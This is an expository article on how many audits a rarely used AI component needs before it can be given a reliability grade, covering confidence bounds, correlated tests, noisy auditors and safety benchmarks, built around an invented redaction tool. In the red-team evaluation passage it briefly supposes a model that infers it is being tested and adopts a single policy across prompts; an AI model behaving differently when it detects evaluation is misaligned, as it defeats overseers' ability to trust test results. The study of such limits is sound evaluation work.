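# How much audit evidence a rarely observed AI component needs before it can be graded

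## What a reliability grade claims and why some components have none

A reliability grade gives a range for how often one part of an AI system fails, and a level of confidence that the true rate lies in that range. An operator can use grades to decide which parts may act unsupervised, which need a second check and which to switch off. Grades come from audits, in which a person or a program checks the result of one use of the part and records success or failure. A part in constant use gathers thousands of checks, but one that the system calls a few dozen times a month gathers very few and may never have enough for a grade. The operator still has to decide, without a grade, what to do the next time the system calls that part.

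A *component* is anything inside an AI system that people can pick out separately and whose behaviour they can judge. Examples include tools, skills, whole models, features inside a neural network, and detectors that screen the output of other components. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as a graph whose nodes are pieces such as attention heads. It argues that research claims about the functions of those pieces need audit standards, which the field does not yet have.

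### An invented example: the redaction tool

In this invented example, a platform handles 1,000,000 requests a month. One request in 20,000 calls a redaction tool, which strips names and account numbers from a document before the platform passes it on. Staff audit one in ten of the tool's 50 monthly uses, which adds five audits a month. The tool's *audit record*, the stored list of checked uses with each marked as success or failure, holds 12 audits, about ten weeks' worth, with no failures. The operator wants to give the tool the grade "fails in at most 1% of uses, with 95% confidence".

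The operator wants to know the tool's *failure probability*, the chance that it fails on one use drawn from its normal conditions of use. Nobody can observe this probability directly, and even a tool that fails once in twenty uses will pass 12 audits in a row more than half the time. The *confidence bound* is the highest failure probability still compatible with the audit record at a chosen confidence level. For 12 audits without a failure, the 95% bound is about 22%, because a tool with that failure probability still has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 12. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 audits without a failure, or five years at the present rate.

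A *prior* is what someone assumes about a component's failure probability before taking its own audits into account. An engineer who thinks redaction is a solved problem will interpret the same 12 audits differently from one who has seen three redaction tools leak. With so few audits, their disagreement comes mostly from their priors.

### A threshold, a confidence level and the conditions

The grade the operator wants has three parts: a threshold (1% of uses), a confidence level (95%) and the conditions of use, here the ordinary documents that users send to this platform. Nobody can check the grade unless it states all three. The conditions are the easiest part to leave out, but they are part of the definition of reliability that NIST, the US standards institute, takes from an international standard: performance "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions".

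AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots, shows how fully one published scale specifies these parts. MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks, runs it, and *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0. The official test gives a system 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazard categories such as violent crime or privacy. An ensemble of language models then judges whether each response violates the benchmark's rules, and the share of violating responses determines the overall grade and the grade for each hazard.

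| Grade | Share of violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | at most half the reference system's share |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's share |
| Fair | from 1.5 times up to 3 times the reference system's share |
| Poor | 3 times the reference system's share or more |

MLCommons sets its reference by taking the two best-scoring models with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and using the worse of their two scores. Most of the grade thresholds therefore move when the reference changes. A chatbot that violates the rules on 1.5% of prompts is Good against a reference of 2% but Fair against a reference of 1%, even if the chatbot hasn't changed. Ghosh and colleagues intend this, since they expect the reference to improve and to raise expectations for everyone, but it makes a grade without a date hard to interpret.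 Excellent has a fixed threshold, which they give as at most 0.1% in one place and less than 0.1% in another. With 1,000 prompts for a hazard, a system with one bad response would meet the first threshold but not the second.

MLCommons states the conditions its grades cover, and they are narrow. The tests consist of one text prompt and one response, in English for version 1.0, and assume users who mean harm to others or themselves but have no expert skill in attacking models. MLCommons' rules require anyone who quotes a grade to give the language, the full benchmark name and version, the system and the date of retrieval.

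The scale's weakness is that it has no confidence level. Ghosh and colleagues think that mistakes by the automatic evaluator are the largest source of error, and they use the rates of those mistakes to compute upper and lower bounds on a system's score. These bounds can span several grades, so a system graded Good might really be Fair or Very Good. Much of the error cancels, though, because the evaluator misjudges the reference system in the same direction. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* also warns that the tests have only "negative predictive power", which means that a good grade shows that the testers did not find a critical weakness.

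### Low grades, missing grades and grades for the evidence

A low grade means that auditors examined the component and found that it failed too often. An *ungraded component* has an audit record too small to support any grade, good or bad. The redaction tool is ungraded, and nothing in its record counts against it. Some schemes also grade the evidence, based on how much testing took place, who did it, or who could have altered the logs. Those grades describe the audit rather than the component, so a component can have a low reliability grade backed by strong evidence.

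A label can easily blur the difference between a mediocre result and a lack of evidence. The *AI Audit Leaflet* from Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, is a short summary of audit results modeled on a nutrition label. Its mock-up, a design preview with made-up results, grades five dimensions of risk from A to E and uses a dash for any stage of the system's life that nobody assessed. The dash keeps unassessed stages separate from graded ones, but the key explains C as "Moderate issues or limited scope", so a reader can't tell whether the auditors found moderate problems or examined very little. In the same mock-up, security gets an overall B, with a B for model evaluation, a B for production and no letter for training data. The comment underneath includes the sentence "Adversarial robustness testing not yet conducted." Three Bs would have produced the same overall grade, so a reader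 who sees only that grade can't tell that anything was left out.

A working draft of the rationale, Eticas' *AI Audit Leaflet* (2026), does better. In it, C means only "Moderate issues", and every leaflet on a language model must report the amount of testing beside the letters, because 94% accuracy on 50 prompts is weaker evidence than 94% on 5,000. But the rules that turn checks into letters don't account for the amount of testing. Each check gets a severity from 0 to 5, and a dimension earns an A if no check exceeds 2 and fewer than half reach 2, so a single check with a severity of 0 is enough for an A.

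Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, keep the fields apart. Their scheme covers AI features built into operating systems, such as Microsoft's Recall, which stores and indexes snapshots of a user's screen. An audit record in their sense (a fuller document than a list of successes and failures) has separate fields for:

- control maturity, meaning how good the safeguard is, from 0 to 3
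- evidence strength, from E1 for a policy statement to E4 for a full validation package
- the outcome of any test
- the status of the claim.

A maturity of 0 requires positive evidence that the safeguard is absent or contradicted. If evidence is missing, the auditor writes UD, for undetermined, and nobody may average a UD with a number or convert it to zero. Chung and Badhe applied these rules to the public documentation of four features from Apple, Google and Microsoft, and rated all four UD on how they control tool use and remote routing.

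Distinguishing a low grade from no grade is hard even for people who are trying. In a small trial, one author and a colleague at Google each coded 20 items with an earlier version of the guide. They agreed on 19. On the last one, the author gave a 1, a low grade, and the colleague wrote UD, meaning no grade, though one disagreement proves little.

Chung and Badhe also consider a hypothetical meeting assistant whose record is much like the redaction tool's, with no leaks in 12 test runs. They class the result as inconclusive unless someone fixed in advance which situations the runs had to cover and repeated the runs after changes to the system. Their concern is coverage rather than the number of runs, but the verdict is the same as for the redaction tool. All this care produces a record that few people can take in at a glance. Recall and Apple's Private Cloud Compute have identical rows of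 labels for different safeguards, and Chung and Badhe call a numeric label "a lossy summary".

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades the audit rather than the system under audit. It scores an audit from 0 to 3 on three criteria: who controls the auditor, how few technical parts the auditor shares with the system, and how well the evidence resists tampering. The lowest score is the grade. An audit by a regulator's appointee gets a 0 if the auditor runs the same model as the system and relies on the system's own account of itself. A high grade on a badly designed audit yields "only well-attested irrelevance", and a 3 would not mean that the system is safe.

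The grade also does not measure coverage. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a provider of verification infrastructure that checked its own records and found 74 web addresses for which it had read exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most its instrument could take in. Such records can resist every form of tampering and still describe only the beginning of a page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore put the scope of each record in its own field. They separate the unknown from the bad less carefully when they score shared parts. If a party will not disclose what its system consists of, the audit can score no higher than 1 on that axis, a rule they summarize as "unknown is not independent". Under Chung and Badhe's rules, the same gap would be a UD.

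A low grade for the redaction tool calls for repair or replacement, while a missing grade calls for more audits or a decision without them. An operator who gives the tool a C for "limited scope" may send engineers to fix a tool that already works. NIST's *Measure*, part of the playbook for its AI risk framework, asks organisations to document the risks that they cannot or will not measure. The operator can do this by marking the tool "ungraded" instead of giving it a C.

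### Where small records come from

Rare use is the obvious cause of a short audit record, and the one an operator can do least about. A component used 50 times a month yields only 50 checks a month even if every use is audited. Operators can also choose to audit only a sample. Auditing one use in ten forgoes 45 of those 50 checks, presumably because someone has to read each document line by line. A new component also has a short record at first, since after its first week it has only one week of audits, however often it is used.

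Version changes are a worse problem because they can keep a record short indefinitely. If the vendor replaces the model inside the redaction tool, the old audits describe a component that no longer exists, and a strict operator resets the count to zero. With a new version every quarter, the record never exceeds 15 audits, or 150 if staff audit every use. Chung and Badhe take the strict approach. They cite Microsoft's 2024 redesign of Recall, which changed its opt-in, isolation and access controls, as a case where a new record should replace inherited labels.

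A benchmark mostly avoids this problem because its makers can write as many prompts as they like. The operator could stage redaction jobs in the same way, but the grade is about the documents that users send. Benchmarks also leave some systems ungraded. MLCommons lists systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA under a separate heading, without grades, because the providers prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to omit the results. A reader might reasonably interpret those missing grades differently from one that is missing because few people need the tool.

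### What to do without a grade

The problem becomes pressing when an operator has to write a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that aviation and nuclear power have long relied on them. According to AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. If the claim is that customers' names never leave the platform, the argument depends on the redaction tool, and the evidence for that step is 12 audits.

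It becomes pressing again in *live monitoring*, where someone watches a system as it handles real requests and steps in when something looks wrong, for example by blocking an action or sending it to a person for review. The operator has to set some rule for the tool's 50 calls a month and cannot wait five years for a grade.

That rule is the *default*, the value or treatment that a scheme gives an ungraded component. One position is that the default should be neutral because missing evidence is not evidence of fault, so the redaction tool neither gains nor loses trust until audits provide some evidence. Others would treat the tool as risky until audits show that it is reliable, and would accept extra checks on tools that turn out to be fine. A third position is to fill the gap with *borrowed evidence*, which means audits of similar components, of earlier versions or of other conditions of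 use. Borrowed evidence supplements *direct evidence*, the audits of the tool itself in the conditions the grade covers, and how much it can add depends on how similar the other components are.

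## How many audits a grade requires

The operator wants to grade the redaction tool as "fails in at most 1% of uses, with 95% confidence", which requires 299 audits without a failure. Simple algebra gives the same number for any component with this target grade, as long as each audit is an independent draw from normal use and the auditor judges it correctly. Dependent or faulty audits provide less evidence, so 299 is a minimum.

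### Audits without a failure

A component with failure probability p passes one audit with probability 1 − p, and passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. One that fails 1% of the time will pass 12 in a row 89% of the time, 100 in a row 37% of the time, and 299 in a row slightly less than 5% of the time. A clean record supports the grade only once it is so long that a component too unreliable for the grade would seldom produce it. If the operator wants confidence C, "seldom" means with a chance of at most 1 − C, and the condition is

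(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

where p is now the highest failure probability that the grade allows. Taking logarithms turns this into n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p). For a 1% threshold and 95% confidence the right-hand side is 298.07, which rounds up to 299.

| Highest failure probability allowed | Clean audits needed at 95% confidence | Time at 5 audits a month | Time at 50 audits a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 6 months | under a month |
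| 5% | 59 | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| 1% | 299 | 5 years | 6 months |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 years | 5 years |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 500 years | 50 years |

The last column shows the best the redaction tool's operator could do with live documents, since the platform calls the tool only 50 times a month. A threshold ten times stricter takes ten times as many audits. Raising the confidence level increases the number much less. At the 1% threshold, 90% confidence takes 230 clean audits and 99% takes 459.

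Safety engineers use similar thresholds. For rarely used parts, the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, allows a failure rate of at most one in 10 uses at its lowest safety integrity level and one in 10,000 at its highest, according to *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024). The redaction tool's 1% would put it on the second-lowest of the four levels.

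The table can also be used to check published grades. AILuminate gives its top grade, "Excellent", for violations on at most 0.1% of prompts. If a chatbot has no violations in the 1,000 prompts for one hazard, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is still 0.3%. This is not an error, because AILuminate attaches no confidence level to the grade. But a buyer who took "Excellent" on one hazard to mean 0.1% with 95% confidence would need about three times as many prompts, also with no violations, to support that reading.

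A quick approximation is that n is about 3/p, because the logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Doctors call this the *rule of three* and use it in the other direction. After n patients without a complication, the true rate is at most 3/n with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urge surgeons to remember the rule when they have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. They give it for n above 30, where it matches the exact figure to the nearest percentage point, according to *The First Positive*, an article on diagnostic tests. For the redaction tool's 12 audits, the rule gives an upper limit of 25%, while the exact limit is 22%.

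### What one failure costs

Suppose that the 150th audit turns up a customer's name that the tool missed. The tool may still deserve its grade, since even a component that fails in only 0.5% of uses will usually fail at least once in 299 audits. To allow for one failure, the operator adds the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) ≤ 1 − C

The second term has a factor of n because the failure could have come at any of the n audits. With one failure, the 1% grade requires at least 473 audits. That is 174 more than with no failures, or almost three years of extra auditing at five a month. A second failure raises the minimum to 628.

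The operator has to choose between these plans before the audits begin. An operator who hopes for 299 clean audits, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473 gives the component two chances to pass. A component that fails exactly 1% of the time would then get the grade about 7.6% of the time, so the real confidence is 92%.

All of this assumes that nobody repairs the tool after the failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. A cautious operator who installs a repaired version would therefore start counting audits again from zero.

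### What 12 clean audits allow

The formula can also be solved for p: setting (1 − p)^12 = 0.05 gives the 22% bound for the redaction tool's 12 clean audits. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, also called "exact" because it uses binomial probabilities instead of an approximation. It is one-sided because the operator cares only about how bad the tool might be.

An observed success rate of 100% does not show this. Neither does the textbook confidence interval, because it estimates uncertainty from the observed rate, and a record with no failures has no observed variation. After 12 audits without a failure, the interval runs from 100% to 100%, just as it would after one.

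The Wilson interval avoids this by working out the spread from each candidate for the true rate. It contains every true success rate q that lies within z standard errors of the observed rate, with z = 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. For a perfect record the observed rate is 1, so the lower end of the interval is the q that satisfies

1 − q = z √(q(1 − q)/n)

Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − q gives 1 − q = z²q/n, so q = n/(n + z²). Since z² is 3.84, this is equivalent to adding almost four failed audits to a perfect record. Twelve clean audits give 12/15.84, or 76%.

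For any success threshold s, the same expression gives the minimum number of clean audits as z²s/(1 − s). A 90% threshold requires 35 clean audits, a 95% threshold 73, and a 99% threshold 381. These minimums matter in practice because at least one service that grades skills for AI agents relies on the Wilson bound.

The Wilson interval requires 381 clean audits where the exact formula required only 299, mostly because the confidence levels differ. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its lower end works like a one-sided bound with 97.5% confidence. At that level the exact test requires 368 clean audits for the 99% threshold and 36 for the 90% threshold, so the two methods nearly agree. Wilson is slightly less strict on short records. After 12 clean audits, its upper bound on the failure probability is 24%, compared with 26% for the exact 97.5% bound. Anyone who publishes a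 "95%" grade should therefore say whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided, because the choice changes the number of audits required at the 99% threshold by about 70.

Bounds like these can mislead when used in further calculations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against this practice and concludes that "It is better to be candid than conservative". *The First Positive* gives an example in which 13,000 tests produced no false positives, so the rule of three puts the false-positive rate between zero and 3 in 13,000. In that example, the chance that a positive result is correct could then be anything from 1.7% to 100%.

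*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism also compounds when people combine several bounds. Suppose a request passes through ten tools, each with 299 clean audits and so a bound of 1%. Adding these gives a bound of 10% on the chance of a failure. But ten tools that each failed 1% of the time would pass all 2,990 audits less than once in ten trillion attempts. If the ten failure probabilities add up to s, the chance of 2,990 clean audits is about e^(−299s), which drops to 5% when s is about 1%. The bound for the whole chain is therefore about 1%, and adding the separate bounds overstates it tenfold.

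### False grades and missed grades

A test can give a component a grade it does not deserve (a false grade) or withhold one it deserves (a missed grade). Engineers call the chances of these errors consumer's risk and producer's risk, because the first error harms the buyer and the second harms the maker. The 95% in the operator's grade limits only the consumer's risk.

| True failure probability | Passes 299 audits with no failure | Passes 473 audits with at most one failure |
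|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% |

Of 1,000 components that fail exactly 1% of the time, the most the grade allows, about 50 will pass the zero-failure test. Components that fail more often are less likely to pass. Components that deserve the grade miss it far more often. One that fails 0.5% of the time, half the allowed rate, passes only 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a component can fail no more than about once in 2,800 uses.

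The only way to reduce missed grades is to run a longer test that allows some failures. A test of about 1,940 audits that allows up to 12 failures would keep the false-grade rate at 5% and pass the component with a 0.5% failure rate about four times in five. It would take 32 years to collect that many audits of the redaction tool.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains that "95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It is often misread as meaning that 95% of the components with the grade deserve it. That share depends on which components the operator tested. Say that 100 out of 1,000 components fail 0.1% of the time and the other 900 fail 1.1% of the time. About 74 of the better ones and 33 of the others would pass, so almost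 a third of the graded components would have false grades. Turning a test result into a probability that a particular component is good enough requires a prior, which is why conservative Bayesian inference starts from what an assessor can justify before any testing.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) describes what looks like a case of false grades in language models. Broadwater sent 90 prompts on risky subjects to four models, collected three responses to each and had another model judge them. GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978. With 100 responses per prompt, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%, counting as a failure any response that was harmful or incoherent, or that did not clearly refuse a harmful request. Broadwater concludes that the three-response test had hidden a large difference.

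Chance cannot explain a gap that wide, though. A model that fails 19.5% of the time would fail about 53 of the 270 responses (three for each of 90 prompts). A score of 0.978 allows at most 12 failures, even if each one lowered the total by only half a point. Something besides the number of responses must have differed between the two measurements, perhaps the way Broadwater combined the scores. Three clean responses are still very weak evidence that a single prompt is safe, because the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 63%.

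### Why 30 audits are enough only for a coarse grade

A scheme may set a single minimum for every grade, such as 30 audits. If all 30 are clean, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, just low enough for a grade of "fails in at most 10% of uses". One failure among the 30 raises the bound to 15%, which is too high for that grade. Under the two-sided Wilson calculation, even 30 clean audits are too few, because a 90% success threshold requires 35.

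A minimum of 30 audits does little to support stricter grades. If a scheme awarded its 1% grade after 30 passes in a row, about 21% of components that fail in one use out of 20 would receive it. Eypasch and colleagues also mention 30, but only as the sample size at which their shortcut becomes accurate. After 30 operations without a disaster, the upper bound on a surgeon's disaster rate is still about 10%.

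The operator can instead let the minimum rise with the grade. The redaction tool would need 29 clean audits to earn "at most 10%" and 59 to earn "at most 5%". It has 12, so the first of these grades would take 17 more, or between three and four months. These are modest claims for a privacy tool, but they would rule out one that leaks a name in every fifth document, which 12 audits cannot do. Moving up the grades on one unbroken clean record does not reduce confidence in the result, because a component must pass the test for the lowest grade it does not deserve before it can get any higher one, and it has at most a 5% chance of doing that.

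### Why sampling cannot show very low failure probabilities

Even the 1% grade may be too weak for the operator's purposes. A tool that fails 1% of the time and handles 50 documents a month has a 40% chance of failing at least once in any month. To reduce that chance to 1%, the tool could fail only about once in 5,000 uses. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 14,904 clean audits, or about 25 years of auditing every document.

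The numbers are far worse in aviation. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a NASA paper, uses the example of a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. The system's mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so waiting for the first failure would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. One failure is too little evidence to keep both kinds of error low when distinguishing this system from one ten times worse. By the paper's calculation, testers would need three failures, which would take 342 years with the same 10,000 copies.

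Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by another route. They imagine an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run without failure for a time t₀. The observer's probability that it will run for a further time t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). The program therefore has a 50% chance of surviving another period as long as the one observed, so the observer must watch a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more. If the operator applied this formula to the redaction tool, counting uses instead of hours, 12 clean audits would give it about a one-in-five chance of getting through next month's 50 documents without a failure. Most people know more about a tool than this observer does, but that extra knowledge doesn't come from the audits.

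Sampling is still practical for claims that allow more frequent failures, but not for claims about very rare ones. Showing that driverless cars kill no more often than human drivers, at roughly one death per 92 million miles, takes 275 million miles without a death, according to a RAND Corporation study that Zhao and colleagues cite. For vehicles that inspect offshore rigs, where one failure in 1,000 miles might be acceptable, the same method takes about 3,000 miles without a failure.

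Butler and Finelli allow one exception that seems to suit a rarely used component. If a system receives few inputs and each test runs much faster than the inputs arrive, testing can take far less time than the same number of real uses. For a system with one input a month and tests that take a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 days instead of the million years. The redaction tool gets 50 inputs a month, and the operator could write a program to feed it staged documents all night. But somebody must also decide whether each output is correct, and this often takes much longer than producing it. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in 2011, they thought that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible and that the doubt was now about the *test oracle*, the person or program that judges the outputs.

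Another drawback of staged documents is that they aren't a random sample of the documents customers send. If one customer document in ten is a scan, and the tool fails on a fifth of scans and on nothing else, its true failure probability is 2%. But if the staged documents include no scans, the tool will pass all of them, whether there are 3,000 or 3 million. The calculated bound on its failure probability will keep shrinking as more are tested, while the tool continues to leak names from customers' scans.

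Goldman and Tsotsos make this argument about image datasets, under the subtitle "Why You Will Never Have Enough Images". They consider the correlation between an image's presence in the test set and the model's success on it. Random selection makes that correlation zero on average, and the error then shrinks as the sample grows. With any other kind of selection, the expected squared error depends on the squared correlation multiplied by the population size and divided by the sample size. There are so many possible images that a tiny correlation is enough to make the estimate unreliable. If there are 10^20 possible images and a billion in the test set, a correlation of about three in ten million produces a typical error of 5 percentage points, the same as a random sample of 100 images would.

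The paper's illustration is less convincing. It assumes a correlation of 0.1 and concludes that testers would have to sample half of all possible images, but by the paper's own limit, a correlation that high cannot occur when the sample is a minute fraction of the population. Nor can anyone measure the correlation from the test set alone, so the argument shows only that a test result could be badly wrong. The paper limits the argument to cases where someone must show that a failure rate is below a threshold, and a reliability grade is such a case. It also accepts that all the X-rays taken at one hospital in a year can serve as a random sample for that hospital, as long as its X-rays change little from year to year. The operator's audits of live documents also count as a random sample if staff pick the one in ten at random. Those audits are slow, but they avoid the non-random sampling that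 makes the fast ones hard to trust.

Another popular way among engineers to avoid lengthy testing is to fix each fault as it appears and project the improvement forward. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system whose estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between its 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Frequent faults show up early and get fixed, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli extended the improvement curve of a real program to the reliability that flight software needs, and found that exposing the last necessary bug would take about 340,000 years.

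Redundancy could also reduce the number of audits required, but only if the redundant components fail independently. If the operator ran two redaction tools in sequence and each independently failed on 1% of documents, both would fail on the same document only once in 10,000. Auditing each tool 299 times would then seem to replace the 29,956 audits that a direct test of the pair requires. However, in an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every version. A smudged scan that causes one redaction tool to fail will probably be hard for the other too. The operator could audit the pair together to check for this, but showing that both fail on at most one document in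 10,000 takes the same 29,956 audits.

Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that the British nuclear industry's guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Later writers credited them with a similar limit for all software. The two rejected this general limit in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), because the limit depends on the system, the claim and how much testing is feasible. Meanwhile, the protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B two decades earlier. By the rule of three, showing that would take 3 billion demands without a failure.

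Anyone who claims a failure probability that low is relying mostly on something other than the test record. Littlewood and Strigini describe an observer who wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but who can test it for only a thousand. The observer must more or less believe that conclusion before the test begins.

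## When an audit counts for less than one observation

The minimum of 299 clean audits holds only if the audits are independent, the judgements are correct and the stopping rule is fixed in advance. Real audit programmes often fail to meet at least one of these conditions, and the same number of audits then supports a weaker claim.

### Audits that resemble each other

Suppose that the redaction tool in the invented example receives documents in batches of ten, each batch from one customer who uses one template. If the tool strips the names from the first document, it will probably do so for the other nine, and auditing those nine adds little. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of the total variation in outcomes that lies between groups. It is 1 if all the documents in a batch always have the same outcome. For groups of m audits, the *design effect* is

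1 + (m − 1)ρ

and the number of audits divided by the design effect is the effective sample size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Kish's work on surveys in 1965 and accepts the average group size for m when groups differ in size.

With ρ = 0.3, the design effect for groups of ten is 3.7, so 300 audits in 30 groups are worth about 81 independent ones. If all 300 are clean, the 95% bound on the failure probability is 3.6% instead of 1%. The operator would need 1,107 audits in such groups to match 299 independent audits, which would take over 18 years at five a month.

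The design effect describes how much an average varies, not the chance of a clean record, and for clean records it gives close to the worst case. If all ten documents share one outcome in 30% of batches and are independent in the rest, ρ is still 0.3, but 300 clean audits count as about 216 independent ones. An operator who doesn't know how the documents resemble each other should use the design effect's figure of 81.

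Auditing more documents from the same customer soon stops helping. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) shows that matching n₀ independent observations takes n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ) observations from a single group. This number becomes infinite when n₀ρ reaches 1, so with ρ = 0.3, one customer's documents can never count for more than about three independent audits. Even with ρ = 0.002, the operator would need 743 audits from one customer to match 299 independent ones.

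Questions in an AI benchmark can resemble each other far more closely. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which tests language models on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation between questions from the same rule averages 0.9, so the design effect is about 40 and the benchmark gives only as much information as 127 to 133 independent questions. Accounting for this widens the margin of error at 75% accuracy from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, which is too wide to separate Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1.

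Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for a 1% threshold at 95% confidence if the trials are approximately independent. If the prompts came in groups of ten with a within-group correlation of ρ = 0.3, the 520 would be equivalent to about 141 independent prompts, which is too few. Kaur also considers a model that infers it is being tested and adopts one policy for every prompt. All the answers then depend on that policy, so extra prompts cannot reveal more about the model's safety than the policy does.

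### When the operator is unsure about independence

Nobody can estimate ρ from a record without failures, because its outcomes don't vary. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, therefore let an assessor be unsure whether tests are independent. Their model has two unknowns: the failure probability x, and the chance λ that another failure follows a failure. When λ equals x, the outcomes are independent. When λ is larger, failures cluster and so do successes, and the chance of n successes in a row is

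(1 − x)(1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n − 1)

If audits are independent, a tool that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 299 in a row. If λ is 0.5, that chance rises to 22%, and it takes 591 clean audits to bring it back down to 5%. If λ is 1, the tool has a 99% chance of passing any number of audits. Salako and Zhao apply this to the target for a protection system at Sizewell B, which is at most one failure in 10,000 demands. A system that misses the target could have a probability of up to 0.9999 of passing every test, however many tests it took.

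Auditing one use in ten, chosen at random, gives some protection, because with λ = 0.5 the correlation between uses ten apart is below 0.1%. It doesn't help against a cause that lasts for months, such as a run of easy documents from one large customer.

Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference, which reports the lowest confidence given by any prior consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs. In their examples, an assessor gives a 5% probability to positive dependence, which makes successes cluster. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence that the system meets its target rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. They prove that confidence eventually falls whenever the assessor gives positive dependence any probability above zero and the prior is a smooth curve with no lump of probability on perfect software. Each further success counts slightly against even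 a very small failure probability, but does not count against the explanation that an unreliable system keeps getting inputs it can handle.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), also by Salako and Zhao, gives a version that needs less information about the prior. In the invented example, suppose that the operator is 75% sure before any audits that the tool fails in at most 0.1% of uses, and gives positive dependence a 5% probability. The lowest confidence in the 1% grade is then:

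| Clean audits | If audits are certainly independent | With a 5% chance of positive dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 77% | 77% |
| 299 | 98% | 90% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |

The last column peaks just below 91%, at about 360 audits, so no clean record, however long, would give this operator 95% confidence. With only 12 audits, doubts about independence hardly matter because the record is too short to prove much.

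The effect can be much larger for stricter claims. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, the 99% bound after 100,000 failure-free tests is 0.000047 if the assessor assumes the tests are independent. If the assessor instead gives positive dependence a probability of 0.35%, the bound is 0.1, about 2,000 times as high.

These are worst cases, in which any dependence is as strong as possible. An operator with reason to think the dependence is mild would lose less confidence. Confidence also doesn't collapse if the software might be perfect. With a 70% prior probability of perfection and a 5% probability of positive dependence, confidence levels off at about 93%. This exception may apply to a simple reactor protection system, but Salako and Zhao don't expect software built on machine learning to be free of faults.

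A few early failures can help because they show that the outcomes don't all have to be the same. A long enough run of later successes can then bring confidence close to certainty. Without failures, the assessor needs other evidence to rule out pessimistic explanations for the successes, such as easy test inputs or an auditor who misses failures.

### Auditors who make mistakes

If the auditor misses one failure in five, a tool that fails 1% of the time appears to fail 0.8% of the time, and the minimum number of failure-free audits rises from 299 to 373. If the auditor misses half the failures, the minimum rises to 598. False alarms make a tool look worse than it is. If the auditor wrongly flags 1% of good redactions, even a perfect tool has only a 5% chance of passing 299 audits without a recorded failure.

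*Noisy but Valid* (2026) accounts for a judge's missed failures and false flags by adjusting the threshold. If a judge catches a share t of failures and wrongly flags a share f of successes, it will flag a share f + (t − f)α of results from a tool that fails at the threshold rate α. Suppose a language model replaces the redaction tool's auditors, catches 80% of leaks and wrongly flags 2% of good redactions. It will flag 2.78% of redactions from a tool at the 1% limit and 2% from a perfect tool. Telling the two tools apart takes roughly 2,500 audits if a perfect tool is to have an 80% chance of passing.

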